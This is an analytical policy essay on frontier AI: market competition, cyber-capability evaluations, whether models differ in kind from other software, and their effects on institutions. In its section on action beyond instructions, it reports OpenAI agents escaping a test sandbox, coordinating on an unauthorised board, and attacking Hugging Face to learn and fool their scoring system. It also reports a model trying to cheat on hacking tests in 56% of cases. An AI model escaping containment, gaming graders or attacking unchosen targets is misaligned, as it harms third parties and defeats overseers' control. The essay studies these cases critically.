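The makers of closed models also don't compete much by cutting prices. Intense price competition occurs among companies that sell access to the same weights. Anthropic launched Claude 4 Sonnet at nearly the same price as the model it replaced, and most closed models' prices never change after launch. Weighted by usage, a closed model's price had a 0.9% chance of changing in a given week, compared with 10.5% for an open model.

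### The changing lead and the open-weight lag

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 once led the index for what Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls a "record run". But from February 2024 to June 2026, the lead changed hands 17 times, or about once every seven weeks.

When AI developers overtake one another, that is a sign of hard competition, but smartphone makers have done the same for years without their phones becoming interchangeable. Few firms are competing, too. Demirer and colleagues counted ten makers of closed models on OpenRouter in December 2025, the same number as in April, against 75 makers of open ones.

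The lag between open-weight models and the frontier bears more directly on the commodity claim, because anyone can host an open model once it catches up. In October 2025 Epoch AI put the average lag at three months, or about 7 points on its index. In May 2026 it put the average since January at four months and 8 points. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score five months earlier. Three days after Kimi K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4. The uncertainty ranges for the Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 Pro scores overlap, so a difference of a point or two means little.

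The lag is similar on another index, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51 in June 2026, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model at the time scored 60.

Both figures may understate how far open models lag. Developers can tune a model to published benchmarks, deliberately or not, and *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private tests. By that estimate, a four-month gap would be closer to eight months. However, the same analysis warns that outside hosts may run open models in a degraded form, which would make the gap look wider than it is.

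Over a four-month lag, or a third of a year, a price that falls 50-fold a year drops by a factor of 50<sup>1/3</sup>, or about 3.7. At 5-fold a year, the factor is 5<sup>1/3</sup>, or about 1.7. A job that costs a buyer $100 today would cost about $27 in four months on the fast estimate and $58 on the slow one.

Capability changes less dramatically. An index that rises steadily by 15 points a year rises 5 points in four months. Epoch AI measured a gap of 8 points between closed and open models, probably because closed models advance in jumps. A strong closed release widens the gap in points immediately, but the lag in months grows gradually until an open model catches up.

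### Which buyers need the newest model

Judging by what they use, most buyers accept models less capable than the best available. In December 2025 the best model scored above 0.7 on the index that Demirer and colleagues used, yet models that scored 0.6 or less handled about 90% of the tokens on OpenRouter. The average score was 0.32 for translation and only 0.51 even for programming, the most demanding kind of use. Developers of translation apps paid about $0.17 per million input tokens, and a better model would presumably have improved their apps very little.

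Frontier models are not interchangeable for a buyer whose job the weaker model cannot reliably finish. Small differences in accuracy add up over a long task. Suppose one model gets each step right 99% of the time and another 95%, and a single mistake ruins the job. Over 32 steps, the better model succeeds in 72% of attempts and the weaker one in 19%. A buyer with that job would not accept the weaker model as a substitute at half the price, and perhaps not at a tenth.

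The gap also matters in competition. Leicht argues in *Cut Off* that competing firms, and defenders who face attackers, need the best AI rather than AI that is good enough. Falling prices don't help them much, because last year's capability gets cheaper for their opponents too. The gap may matter less to a translation service, even one with competitors, because its customers may not notice the difference between two competent translations. For a bank, the risk is that an attacker with better AI could find a flaw in its software before its own staff do.

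### The lag on cyber tasks

Computer security is therefore a good place to check whether the general lag holds where it matters most. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, reports that the best open models trailed closed models by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

AISI tested models in two ways. The first test used 70 separate tasks, ranging in difficulty from technically minded beginners to experts with ten years' experience. On these, GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. In the second, a model had to attack simulated networks from start to finish without help. The one AISI describes in detail has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, by AISI's estimate. There GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus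 4.5, released the previous November. Small differences adding up would explain the larger lag on long attacks, although AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it used few networks. The networks also had no active defenders.

Open models were also cheaper, but the size of the gap depends on whether one compares tokens or tasks. At advertised prices, 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a ratio of 71. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus cost $12.50 and DeepSeek $0.28, a ratio of 45. The second ratio is smaller probably because DeepSeek's model needed more tokens for each task.

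AISI warned against assuming that open-weight models would stay 4 to 7 months behind closed ones. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had ever measured, and its comparison did not show whether open models would make similar jumps. If the lag had continued, an open-weight model would have matched Mythos Preview between August and November.

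By the end of October, none of the published tests showed such a match:

- GLM-5.2 was good at detecting flaws. The security company Semgrep found that it beat Anthropic's coding agent at spotting one common type, at about an eighth of the cost of frontier models. But Semgrep's technology chief told SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* that Mythos stood out for turning flaws into working attacks, and that "nothing open-weight is close to that". The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) likewise rated GLM-5.2 well below the strongest closed American models.
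- Moonshot's Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 in a joint test by the two governments' institutes. It still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.
- GLM-5.3 led the open models in October. It scored where the closed frontier had stood 6 to 7 months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The model was already out by late August, so if Epoch AI counted back from its release, the comparison lands in the first weeks of 2026, before Mythos Preview.

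GLM-5.3 has come closer on part of the job. At the end of October, Epoch AI reported that the model had written working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 each. It started from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users, and such fixes show where the flaws are. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that two earlier studies found smaller or open models could reproduce much of Anthropic's published analysis of particular bugs, but one of the studies similarly gave its models the relevant code. Finding that code among millions of lines is a large part of the work.

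Closed rivals caught up faster. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 beat Mythos Preview on a test of writing attacks within about three months, according to SC Media. OpenAI then limited the model's strongest security functions to vetted users, so a buyer Anthropic had turned away could not get them from OpenAI without being vetted there.

### Revenue, scarcity and selected customers

Oil companies earn large revenues from a commodity, so the laboratories' revenue does not settle whether frontier models are commodities. It is nonetheless a common argument against the commodity claim. Anthropic's sales, for example, were running at more than $65 billion a year by August 2026, according to a figure cited by the consultancy SemiAnalysis. High revenue shows that customers want a product, but not that the seller can charge more than its competitors, which a commodity seller cannot do. To judge that, we would need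 to know how much of Anthropic's revenue depends on a premium over rivals, and whether that premium lasts.

Competition from open models may soon show whether frontier models are interchangeable. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's growth. In January 2025, by contrast, DeepSeek's model frightened investors but, in their view, did no economically valuable work. If Anthropic's customers stay despite paying several times the price of open models, the models are not interchangeable, even if their benchmark scores are similar.

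Costs at the frontier are stronger evidence against the claim. Ordinary software costs almost nothing to supply to one more customer, but each answer from a large model uses scarce chips. Leicht argues that frontier capability has been getting more expensive for years even as older capability gets cheaper. For example, Zvi reports in *Claude Mythos #2* that Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens once the free credits ran out. Training is expensive too. DeepSeek's reported cost of about $6 million covered only one phase of computing, and Kannegieter cites estimates of many hundreds of millions for its hardware.

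Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to its launch partners and a little over 40 other organisations. Other companies could not switch to it at any price, so the test for a commodity does not apply. Leicht expects such restricted access to become normal, because developers fear misuse, want to stop competitors from training on their models' answers, and lack the chips to serve everyone. He predicts that a new model will go first to security agencies and trusted defenders, then to vetted firms, and to everybody else only months later and in limited form.

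He has proved only partly right. The general abilities reached the public in June, about two months after the restricted release, while the most dangerous ones remained limited to selected users.

### Two parts of one market

In July 2026 Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, wrote in the Wall Street Journal that the market was "splitting in two". In the passage quoted in Simple Model's *Turning Off AI Has Consequences*, he describes a narrow frontier, where American models are the best in the world, and a broad market for everyday work such as routine coding. Mozilla publishes open-source software and has an interest in this view, but the evidence largely supports it. Financial market prices seem to reflect a similar split. Borri, Tsyvinski and Liu (2026) find in *AI Premium* that the premium they infer from these prices is tied to experienced users and long prompts, and not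 to casual or open-weight use.

The everyday part of the market is still some way from being a commodity market like wheat. Companies that host identical weights charge different prices and still keep their customers, and through 2025 many buyers paid about ten times as much for a closed model as for an open one with the same score. Models for everyday use are becoming interchangeable in a looser sense, because a buyer who wants to leave a supplier can find an adequate substitute at a low price.

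The line between the two parts also keeps moving, because a capability joins the everyday part once open models reach it. This has recently taken around four months on general benchmarks and somewhat longer on cyber tasks. The line can also fall within a single model, as it did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

The American order of June 2026 gave buyers another reason to distinguish between suppliers. As Krikorian wrote, buyers everywhere learned from it that the most capable AI on the market has a shutdown switch, unlike a downloaded model. For everyday work, some firms may therefore choose open weights even where a closed model is slightly better, but firms that need a frontier model have no such alternative yet.

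## Whether frontier models differ in kind from other software

Software can be expensive and hard to replace and still be ordinary, as airline booking systems are. So existing law might be enough for frontier models even if they are not interchangeable. People who want special rules on access usually make the stronger claim that these models differ in kind from other software.

### What would count as a difference in kind

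The claim that frontier models differ in kind from other software supports access rules only if the models have a property that ordinary software lacks and that matters for who should have access. Many properties meet only one of these conditions. A frontier model needs racks of specialised chips to run, which is unusual for a program but no reason to restrict who uses it. The ability to break into computers is a reason for caution, but people have written programs that do this for decades.

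Four familiar kinds of program make good comparisons:

- A compiler translates the code that programmers write into instructions that a processor can run.
- A vulnerability scanner checks computers against a list of known flaws.
- A penetration-testing kit is a collection of ready-made attacks. Companies hire testers to try them on their own networks, and criminals use the same kits.
- A worm copies itself from one computer to the next without anyone's help.

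A government can restrict something that differs only in degree from what it allows. Many countries, for example, let the public buy small fireworks but reserve large ones for licensed operators. If frontier models differ from other software only in degree, people who want restrictions can still argue for them, but they have to show how dangerous a particular model is.

### The three problems of 2023

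Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, gave the argument its best-known form. The 24 authors came from universities, policy institutes and companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They identified three problems:

1. Unexpected capabilities: a model can acquire dangerous abilities that nobody predicted, and nobody may notice them until after release.
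2. Deployment safety: a developer cannot reliably stop people from using a released model to cause harm.
3. Proliferation: other people can soon get the same capabilities by downloading the model, stealing it or building their own.

They wrote that these problems make regulating frontier models "fundamentally different from the regulation of other software". Rules for places that use software, such as hospitals, will not prevent harm if criminals obtain a model with an unknown dangerous ability.

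Proliferation is the least distinctive of these problems, because ordinary software leaks too. It makes a dangerous program harder to contain, but it isn't what makes the program dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues give the example of Meta's LLaMA model, which the company shared only with approved researchers in February 2023. Within a week, users had posted the weights on several public websites. In an earlier leak of ordinary software, a group published attack tools taken from the US National Security Agency in April 2017. A month later, the WannaCry worm used one of them and disrupted British hospitals.

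The remaining two problems break down into more specific properties. Critics and supporters of access rules mostly argue about five: capabilities that nobody specified, useful skills that developers cannot separate from harmful ones, a reduced need for expertise, actions that go beyond instructions, and help in building the next model.

### Capabilities nobody specified

Programmers decide what a compiler will do and then write the code to do it. If it does anything else, they have made a mistake. A model's developers choose its data and training methods, and then have to test the result to find out what it can do.

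Anderljung and colleagues report that language models abruptly became good at unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi as they grew larger. Researchers dispute whether such jumps are as sudden as they look, since a model's overall error rate tends to fall smoothly. But even if every skill improves gradually, a developer has to test for a skill to know how good the model is at it, and nobody can test for everything. Users also keep finding new abilities after release. They discovered, for example, that some models solve harder problems when told to reason step by step.

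Even specialists have trouble predicting progress. AISI measures how long a human expert would need for the hacking tasks that models complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The measurements are rough for the longest tasks, because only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more.

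OpenAI also needed weeks of experiments to learn what its own model could do, whereas the makers of a vulnerability scanner would not. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, because of strong test results over the previous few days, the company could not rule out its highest level of cyber danger for Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI did not conclude until 1 September that Astra had reached that level.

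One objection is that ordinary software has unplanned abilities too. A flaw in a program for reading documents, for example, may let an intruder take over the computer. However, the maker can usually repair such a flaw without changing the rest of the program, whereas nobody knows how to remove a model's hacking skills so cleanly. A better objection is that saying "nobody specified" these abilities overstates the surprise. Companies deliberately train models to write and repair code, and anyone could have guessed that such models would become better at attacking it. But the companies could not tell in advance how good the models would become, or when.

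With that qualification, this is the best candidate for a difference in kind. It also matters for access, because a developer who does not yet know what a model can do cannot know who can safely have it. But this reason for restricting access weakens as testers and users learn more about the model.

### Useful skills that come with harmful ones

People have to find a security flaw before they can repair or exploit it, so a model that is good at finding flaws is useful to both defenders and attackers.

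Stated this way, the property is common in ordinary software. A vulnerability scanner gives the same report to a network's administrator and an intruder. A compiler turns ransomware code into a working program just as it does hospital software, and nobody vets the people who download compilers.

Frontier models differ from other software mainly in how hard it is for the developer to remove a harmful capability. The maker of a penetration-testing kit can delete one attack without affecting the others. A model's developer can leave some material out of the training data, which may work for facts about a particular virus. This is harder for hacking, because fixing a program takes much the same understanding of code as attacking it. So the developer mostly trains the model to refuse harmful requests and adds filters around it.

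These safeguards are imperfect. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. OpenAI also has filters and monitoring that may catch requests the model doesn't refuse. The company expected the safeguards to interfere with more legitimate work than it would like, including work by network defenders.

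If a provider cannot separate the skills, it can try to separate the users by giving the full model only to people it has checked. This is the main argument for tiered access, and it does not depend on the model being mysterious or hard to predict. But it applies only to skills dangerous enough to justify the checks. Every general-purpose model can help write honest and dishonest advertising, for example, and few people would require an identity check for that.

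### How much expertise the user needs

Penetration-testing kits have long let people carry out attacks they could not have written. But users can choose only among attacks that someone has already written, and software makers can study the same kits and fix the flaws those attacks exploit. A model that finds a new flaw and writes an attack that exploits it does the work of the expert who wrote the kit.

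AISI's 32-step simulated company network is the most informative public test of whether frontier models differ in kind from other software. In April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview became the first model to take over the whole network, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The gap was much smaller on short, separate tasks. UC Today notes that Mythos Preview was broadly comparable to other leading models at the "apprentice" level.

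In May, AISI tested a later saved version of the same model, which took over the network in 6 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few to say how much the model had improved. A model with a constant success rate of 45% would succeed in three or fewer of ten attempts about a quarter of the time, and in six or more about a quarter of the time. The newer version also completed a second simulated network, called Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. This is stronger evidence of improvement, because the earlier version had never completed it.

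Even a 30% success rate may be enough for an attacker who can try again. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is 1 − 0.7<sup>3</sup>, or about 66%. For ten attempts, it is about 97%. But these figures assume that nobody notices the failures. AISI's network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI had also told the model to attack and given it access to the network. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once somebody had given it access.

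OpenAI's evidence on Astra concerns harder targets. Its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, has a "Critical" level for cyber capability, which a model reaches if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws of all levels of severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems, and write working attacks for them, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when somebody gives it only a general goal.

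The second condition is close to a definition of hacking without expertise. OpenAI's main evidence came from expert-led tests, in which Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that could run commands on the computer. In a similar attack on an operating system, it went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control. Astra also scored 100% on a benchmark called ExploitBench, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public between June and August 2026. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found two flaws that nobody had reported.

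No penetration-testing kit can do this. But OpenAI tested its own product, and the published results come from the version for vetted users. OpenAI also did not measure how far a person with no training would get with Astra, which matters most here.

Researchers have tested that question directly in biology. In a randomised trial, 153 novices attempted laboratory work of the kind needed to make a virus. One group could use AI models from mid-2025, and the other had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the work, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group. Anderljung and colleagues count a capability as dangerous only if it adds significantly to what people could do without the model, and by that standard the trial found no dangerous capability.

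The trial cannot rule out an effect, however. The percentages are four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, the researchers would probably have missed an effect large enough to double the success rate. The models were also more than a year old by late 2026, and no comparable trial has used newer ones. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a model that scores highly on biology questions can turn novices into competent laboratory workers. The need for expertise may fall much faster in hacking, where the model can carry out the attack itself, than in laboratory work, where a novice has to carry out the model's advice by hand.

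### Sceptical experts and interested companies

Some security experts doubt that Mythos Preview was as large a step as it looked. In Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published in April 2026, Bruce Schneier and David Lie accept that the model had impressive successes. It turned flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 usable attacks, while Anthropic's previous best model had managed two. But they call the announcement a highlight reel. Anthropic reported that its contractors agreed with the model about the severity of flaws in 89% of 198 cases, but it did not report how often the model raised false alarms. Other researchers have found that similar models that catch nearly every real flaw also report plausible ones in code that is already correct.

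A model that makes many mistakes needs a more expert user. If it reports 1,000 flaws and only 50 are real, somebody has to recognise the other 950 as false alarms, and a novice can't. False alarms are less of a problem for attacks than for flaws, because an attacker can test an attack on a copy of the program. The 181 Firefox attacks are therefore harder to dismiss than a long list of suspected flaws.

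Schneier and Lie point out that language models do best on software that resembles their training data, such as popular browsers and open-source projects. They expect Mythos Preview to be weaker on medical devices, industrial controls and regional banking systems, unless the user is an expert in that field. If they are right, the model helps experts more than novices on systems where an attack could do great damage. Schneier and Lie also cite the security company Aisle, which reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller public models, although such tests can leave out the work of finding the relevant code.

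The companies also profit from claims of danger. Calling a product "too dangerous to release" flatters it and can justify selling it only to chosen customers. OpenAI set a precedent in February 2019, when it withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared misuse. It released the model that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

The commercial motive is a good reason to discount what OpenAI says about Astra until outsiders have repeated the tests. It is a weaker objection to the Mythos Preview results, because AISI is a government body with nothing to sell, and it published the limits of its test along with the score. A finding of danger can also cost a company money. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards, which a company seeking only publicity would probably not have done.

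### Action beyond instructions

A computer worm can do things its author does not want. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a worm that spread much faster than he had intended and disabled thousands of machines. But every step it took was in the code he had written. He had misjudged the combined effect of those steps.

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a closed environment where the company was testing how well they could attack software. They then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets online. Nobody had chosen Hugging Face as a target. OpenAI called the behaviour unintended and took about a week to discover that its own agents were responsible, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

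Three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices investigating what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hack that lasted several days and that the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. About 1,200 agents communicated on the board, and some 700 of them joined the attack. According to the investigators, the main purpose was to learn how the automatic scoring system worked so that the agents could fool it.

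The incident only partly fits the description "beyond instructions", because the agents were still pursuing the task they had been given, or at least the score for it. OpenAI had asked them to attack software, allowed them far more computation than its customers get, and set some problems that may have been impossible. It had also left off the safeguards it uses in its public products. These conditions are very different from those in which an ordinary customer asks a hosted model to plan a holiday.

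Later tests suggest that this behaviour does not simply follow from capability. OpenAI gave two models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to cheat this way in 56% of the tests. Astra never did, although it is the better hacker. OpenAI designed the test after the incident and ran it on its own model, so the result does not show that the problem is solved. But if the more capable model does not behave this way, the behaviour depends at least partly on training and cannot be what defines a frontier model.

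Frontier models can act beyond their instructions, unlike compilers, scanners, kits and even worms, none of which chooses a new target or devises a new method. However, this difference is little help in deciding who should have access. Checking a customer's identity does not help when the customer is honest and the danger comes from the agent. Safety depends more on where the agent runs, which systems it can reach, and whether somebody is watching and can stop it. OpenAI treats malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model as separate routes to harm, and notes that the second also exists inside the company, before any customer has access.

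### Help in building successors

Programmers have used one version of a compiler to build the next for decades, so software that helps produce its successor is not new. But a compiler only translates improvements that people have thought of. A model would differ in kind from a compiler if it suggested the improvements, ran the experiments and judged the results.

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how close its models are to this. In September 2026 it reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led each part. Earlier in the year, it had reported that Claude wrote most of the company's code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives the share as 80%, while The Decoder's headline, *Anthropic says Claude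 now writes over 90% of its code*, gives it as over 90%. Either share is a poor measure of progress because people can ask Claude for a lot of code that nobody needs.

The pace of research is a better measure, and it has changed less. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI has made its research significantly faster, but that it does not believe the work is moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

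These figures are compatible. Suppose the 26% of work that Claude leads used to take 26% of the time, and now takes none. If the rest takes as long as before, research becomes 1 / (1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. To double the pace, AI would have to remove half the total time. In practice, Claude also speeds up work that people lead, while some of the time saved goes into checking. The Next Web reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

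Anthropic describes three possible futures, according to The Decoder. In the first, progress stalls. In the second, where Anthropic places itself, AI makes researchers far more productive but people still set the direction. In the third, AI systems improve themselves without people, which would clearly make frontier models different in kind from any compiler. On the evidence of 2026, they do not yet differ in this way, but a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is fast enough that this could soon change.

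This property is unusual because its importance for access depends on who the customer is. A rival laboratory could use a model that is good at AI research to catch up, while it makes no difference whether a bakery has one. The developer benefits first, since it can use the model for research before selling it to anyone, and rules about customers do not affect that use.

### The combination

Most of the five properties have some precedent in ordinary software, but no ordinary program comes close to having them all:

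| Property | Compiler | Vulnerability scanner | Penetration-testing kit | Worm | Frontier model in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makers learn its abilities only by testing | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Useful and harmful functions are hard to separate | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| Reduces the expertise a user needs | For programming | For finding known flaws | For known attacks | For spreading a written attack | For new attacks, probably; for laboratory biology, unproven |
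| Takes steps nobody wrote or requested | No | No | No | No | Yes, in some tests |
| Helps to build its successor | Translates it | No | No | No | Does part of the research |

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that concern about AI rests on a combination of properties, such as working across many domains, using external tools and carrying out long sequences of actions, rather than any single one. Their subject is far more extreme than access policy, but the reasoning applies here. A compiler's maker cannot separate its useful functions from its harmful ones, but this poses little danger because the user has to supply all the expertise. A penetration-testing kit supplies expertise, but its makers know exactly what is in it. A frontier model may supply expertise that its makers did not know it had and cannot remove.

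This is a good case for a difference in kind, but people who want special rules for frontier models usually need to show more. GPT-2 also had abilities that nobody had specified, and its developers could not separate its useful skills from its harmful ones either. The same is true of every general-purpose language model since, including small ones that run on a laptop. Mythos Preview and Astra differ from those models mainly in how good they are at particular things, such as breaking into computers. Frontier models therefore differ mostly in degree from harmless chatbots, even though both differ in kind from ordinary software. A rule that restricts only the dangerous models has to set a threshold on some scale, and the choice of scale matters a great deal.

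### When a frontier model falls behind

A problem with defining frontier models relative to other models is that a model loses the label when a better one comes out, even though it can still do everything it could before.

A relative rule covers a model if its capability, *c*, is at least *F* − *k*, where *F* is the capability of the best model at the time and *k* is how far behind a frontier model may be. A fixed rule covers it if *c* is at least *T*, a level someone chose because it is dangerous. *F* rises with every record while *T* stays fixed, so a model that stays the same eventually drops out of the relative rule but not the fixed one.

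AISI's results on the 32-step network can illustrate this. Suppose a relative rule covers every model within 8 steps of the best average, and a fixed rule covers every model that averages at least 20 steps. In April 2026 the best average was 22, so the relative rule would have covered models that averaged 14 or more, including Mythos Preview at 22 and Opus 4.6 at 16. The fixed rule would have covered only Mythos Preview. If a new model then averages 31, the relative rule's cutoff rises to 23, and Mythos Preview is covered only by the fixed rule. Yet it can still take over the same network as often as before, so a clinic with a similar network is no safer.

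The relative rule also has the opposite problem. GPT-2 was among the best language models in the world in early 2019, so it would have been a frontier model under any relative definition, and it would still be one today if progress had stopped there.

Being at the frontier therefore cannot itself be a difference in kind. A model can lose that status overnight, without changing, when another company trains a more capable one, just as a building stops being the tallest in the world when somebody finishes a taller one.

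Relative definitions are still useful because the newest and most capable models, which nobody has had much time to study, are the most likely to have dangerous abilities that no one has noticed. Anderljung and colleagues defined frontier models as those that could be dangerous, because a developer has to take precautions before knowing whether they are. They admitted that this makes the definition hard to apply, and some of them preferred to define the frontier by the pursuit of new and broad capabilities. That alternative seems right for deciding which models to test first, but the decision to keep a model from the public after testing should depend on how dangerous it is.

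A fixed threshold can also use the wrong measure, as legal thresholds for training compute do. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, expects rules tied only to the scale of training to be incomplete. The threshold has to be based on what the model can do, as OpenAI's Critical level is. OpenAI first published its framework in December 2023, long before any of its models came near such a level, and Astra will not drop below the Critical level merely because a competitor releases something better.

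However, the wording of that level leaves room for judgement. It refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", and people can disagree about how many systems count as "many". The test also becomes harder to meet as defenders improve. If software makers use models like Astra to find and repair most of the flaws in browsers and operating systems, an unchanged Astra might one day fail to break into them and would no longer meet the definition. It would then be sensible to lift a restriction, because the danger would have fallen. Under a relative rule, the restriction would end when a better model came out, whether or not anyone had repaired the flaws.

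An old model can also become more dangerous without further training. Anderljung and colleagues compare a model to a carpenter, whose abilities depend on the available tools. Somebody may connect last year's model to better software, or let it work longer on each problem. AISI allowed each attempt on its network up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit. As tokens get cheaper, more people can afford to exceed it. A model released below a fixed threshold could therefore cross it a year later, just as a relative definition was about to stop covering the model. A regulator would have to retest some old models, which OpenAI and other developers have less commercial reason to test than new ones.

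A developer may still release a model that has crossed a threshold. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company released Astra broadly on 3 September, two days after declaring that the model had reached the Critical level. It relied on safeguards for the general public and planned to give the strongest hacking functions to a small group of testers first. Restrictions on a model that stays above the threshold can also be lifted once an open-weight model has the same dangerous skill, because they no longer protect anyone.

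## Whether frontier models change institutions, and who sets the terms of use

A danger threshold like OpenAI's would not cover a model that hurts nobody but changes who makes decisions. Some people want a separate category for frontier AI because they expect it to reshape institutions in this way, regardless of how good it is at breaking into computers.

### What the claim has to show

An institution is a lasting set of rules and roles that determines who makes decisions. *Is AI a Death Sentence for Civic Institutions?* (Rozenshtein, Silbey and Hartzog, 2026) discusses how institutions differ from organisations. The free press is an institution, and it can lose its authority even if all the organisations that publish newspapers stay in business.

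Danger and institutional change can occur separately. A criminal who uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers does great harm, but the police and courts deal with him as they always have. A model that marks essays, ranks job applicants and drafts rulings may never cause an accident, yet it could take decisions away from teachers, managers and judges.

Older technologies changed institutions too. Electric motors led owners to redesign their factories, and computers let governments keep searchable files on every taxpayer. Anyone who claims that frontier models are a category of their own therefore has to show either that the models take over judgement that people used to exercise, or that the companies that make them gain authority that governments used to hold.

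### Models as a successor to print and bureaucracy

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) groups large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies rather than with steam and electricity. Shalizi (2025), a co-author, defines a cultural technology as one that changes how ideas pass from one mind to another. A social technology coordinates the decisions of many people, usually by compressing what they know into something simpler. A market price does this for buyers and producers, who can respond to it without understanding the whole economy.

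Such summaries leave things out. Farrell and colleagues cite central banks that reduced the financial economy to a few variables, paid little attention to housing, and missed the trouble that led to the crisis of 2008. Large models similarly compress an enormous body of text and let people rearrange it in new ways. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is drawing on the letters of thousands of earlier applicants.

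If that is right, an institution that relies on a model should expect uneven results. Models tend to be most accurate on situations common in their training data and least accurate on rare ones. A benefits office using a model might therefore handle routine claims well but mishandle unusual ones, and the people who make those may be the ones who most need an official's judgement.

Farrell and colleagues point out that societies built further institutions to limit the harm from earlier technologies, such as libel law for print and deposit insurance for banking. These mostly govern what people do with the technology, but print was also subject to access rules in England, which licensed printing until 1695.

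The weakest part of their argument is the claim that it is a mistake to see large models as agents. Farrell and Shalizi repeated it in *AI as Social Technology* (2026), where they reject the idea that large models are on their way to becoming agents with motives of their own. Weeks later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Even if those agents had no motives beyond a test score, they chose a target, which a library catalogue, one of Farrell and colleagues' comparisons, doesn't do. The comparison with bureaucracies is better, because bureaucracies also act in ways that no single person intended, but it gives no reason to treat the control of AI agents as a distraction.

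### Whether AI erodes institutions

Hartzog and Silbey (2025), both law professors, are far more pessimistic in *How AI Destroys Institutions*. They argue that institutions such as the rule of law, higher education and the free press stay legitimate as they adapt because people in them develop expertise, argue with one another and answer for what they decide. In their view, AI erodes expertise, short-circuits decisions and isolates people. For instance, a junior lawyer who has a model write every brief may never learn to judge one, and an official who accepts a model's score skips the discussion in which a colleague might have spotted a mistake.

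Hartzog and Silbey think the damage AI does to democratic institutions comes mostly from systems that work exactly as intended, rather than from misuse, according to Stanford CIS's *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*. Safety tests for dangerous capabilities would not detect this damage.

The main difficulty with Hartzog and Silbey's argument is causation. A review of their article in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, notes that polls have shown trust in institutions falling for years. Something other than chatbots must have caused much of that decline. Hartzog and Silbey infer AI's effects from its design, which is a good way to find out what to look for, but measuring those effects would require comparing courts or universities that adopted AI heavily with similar ones that did not. Their conclusion that current AI is "a death sentence for civic institutions"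 is much stronger than this reasoning can support. They also overlook cases such as a court that uses AI for routine paperwork so that its judges have more time for hard cases.

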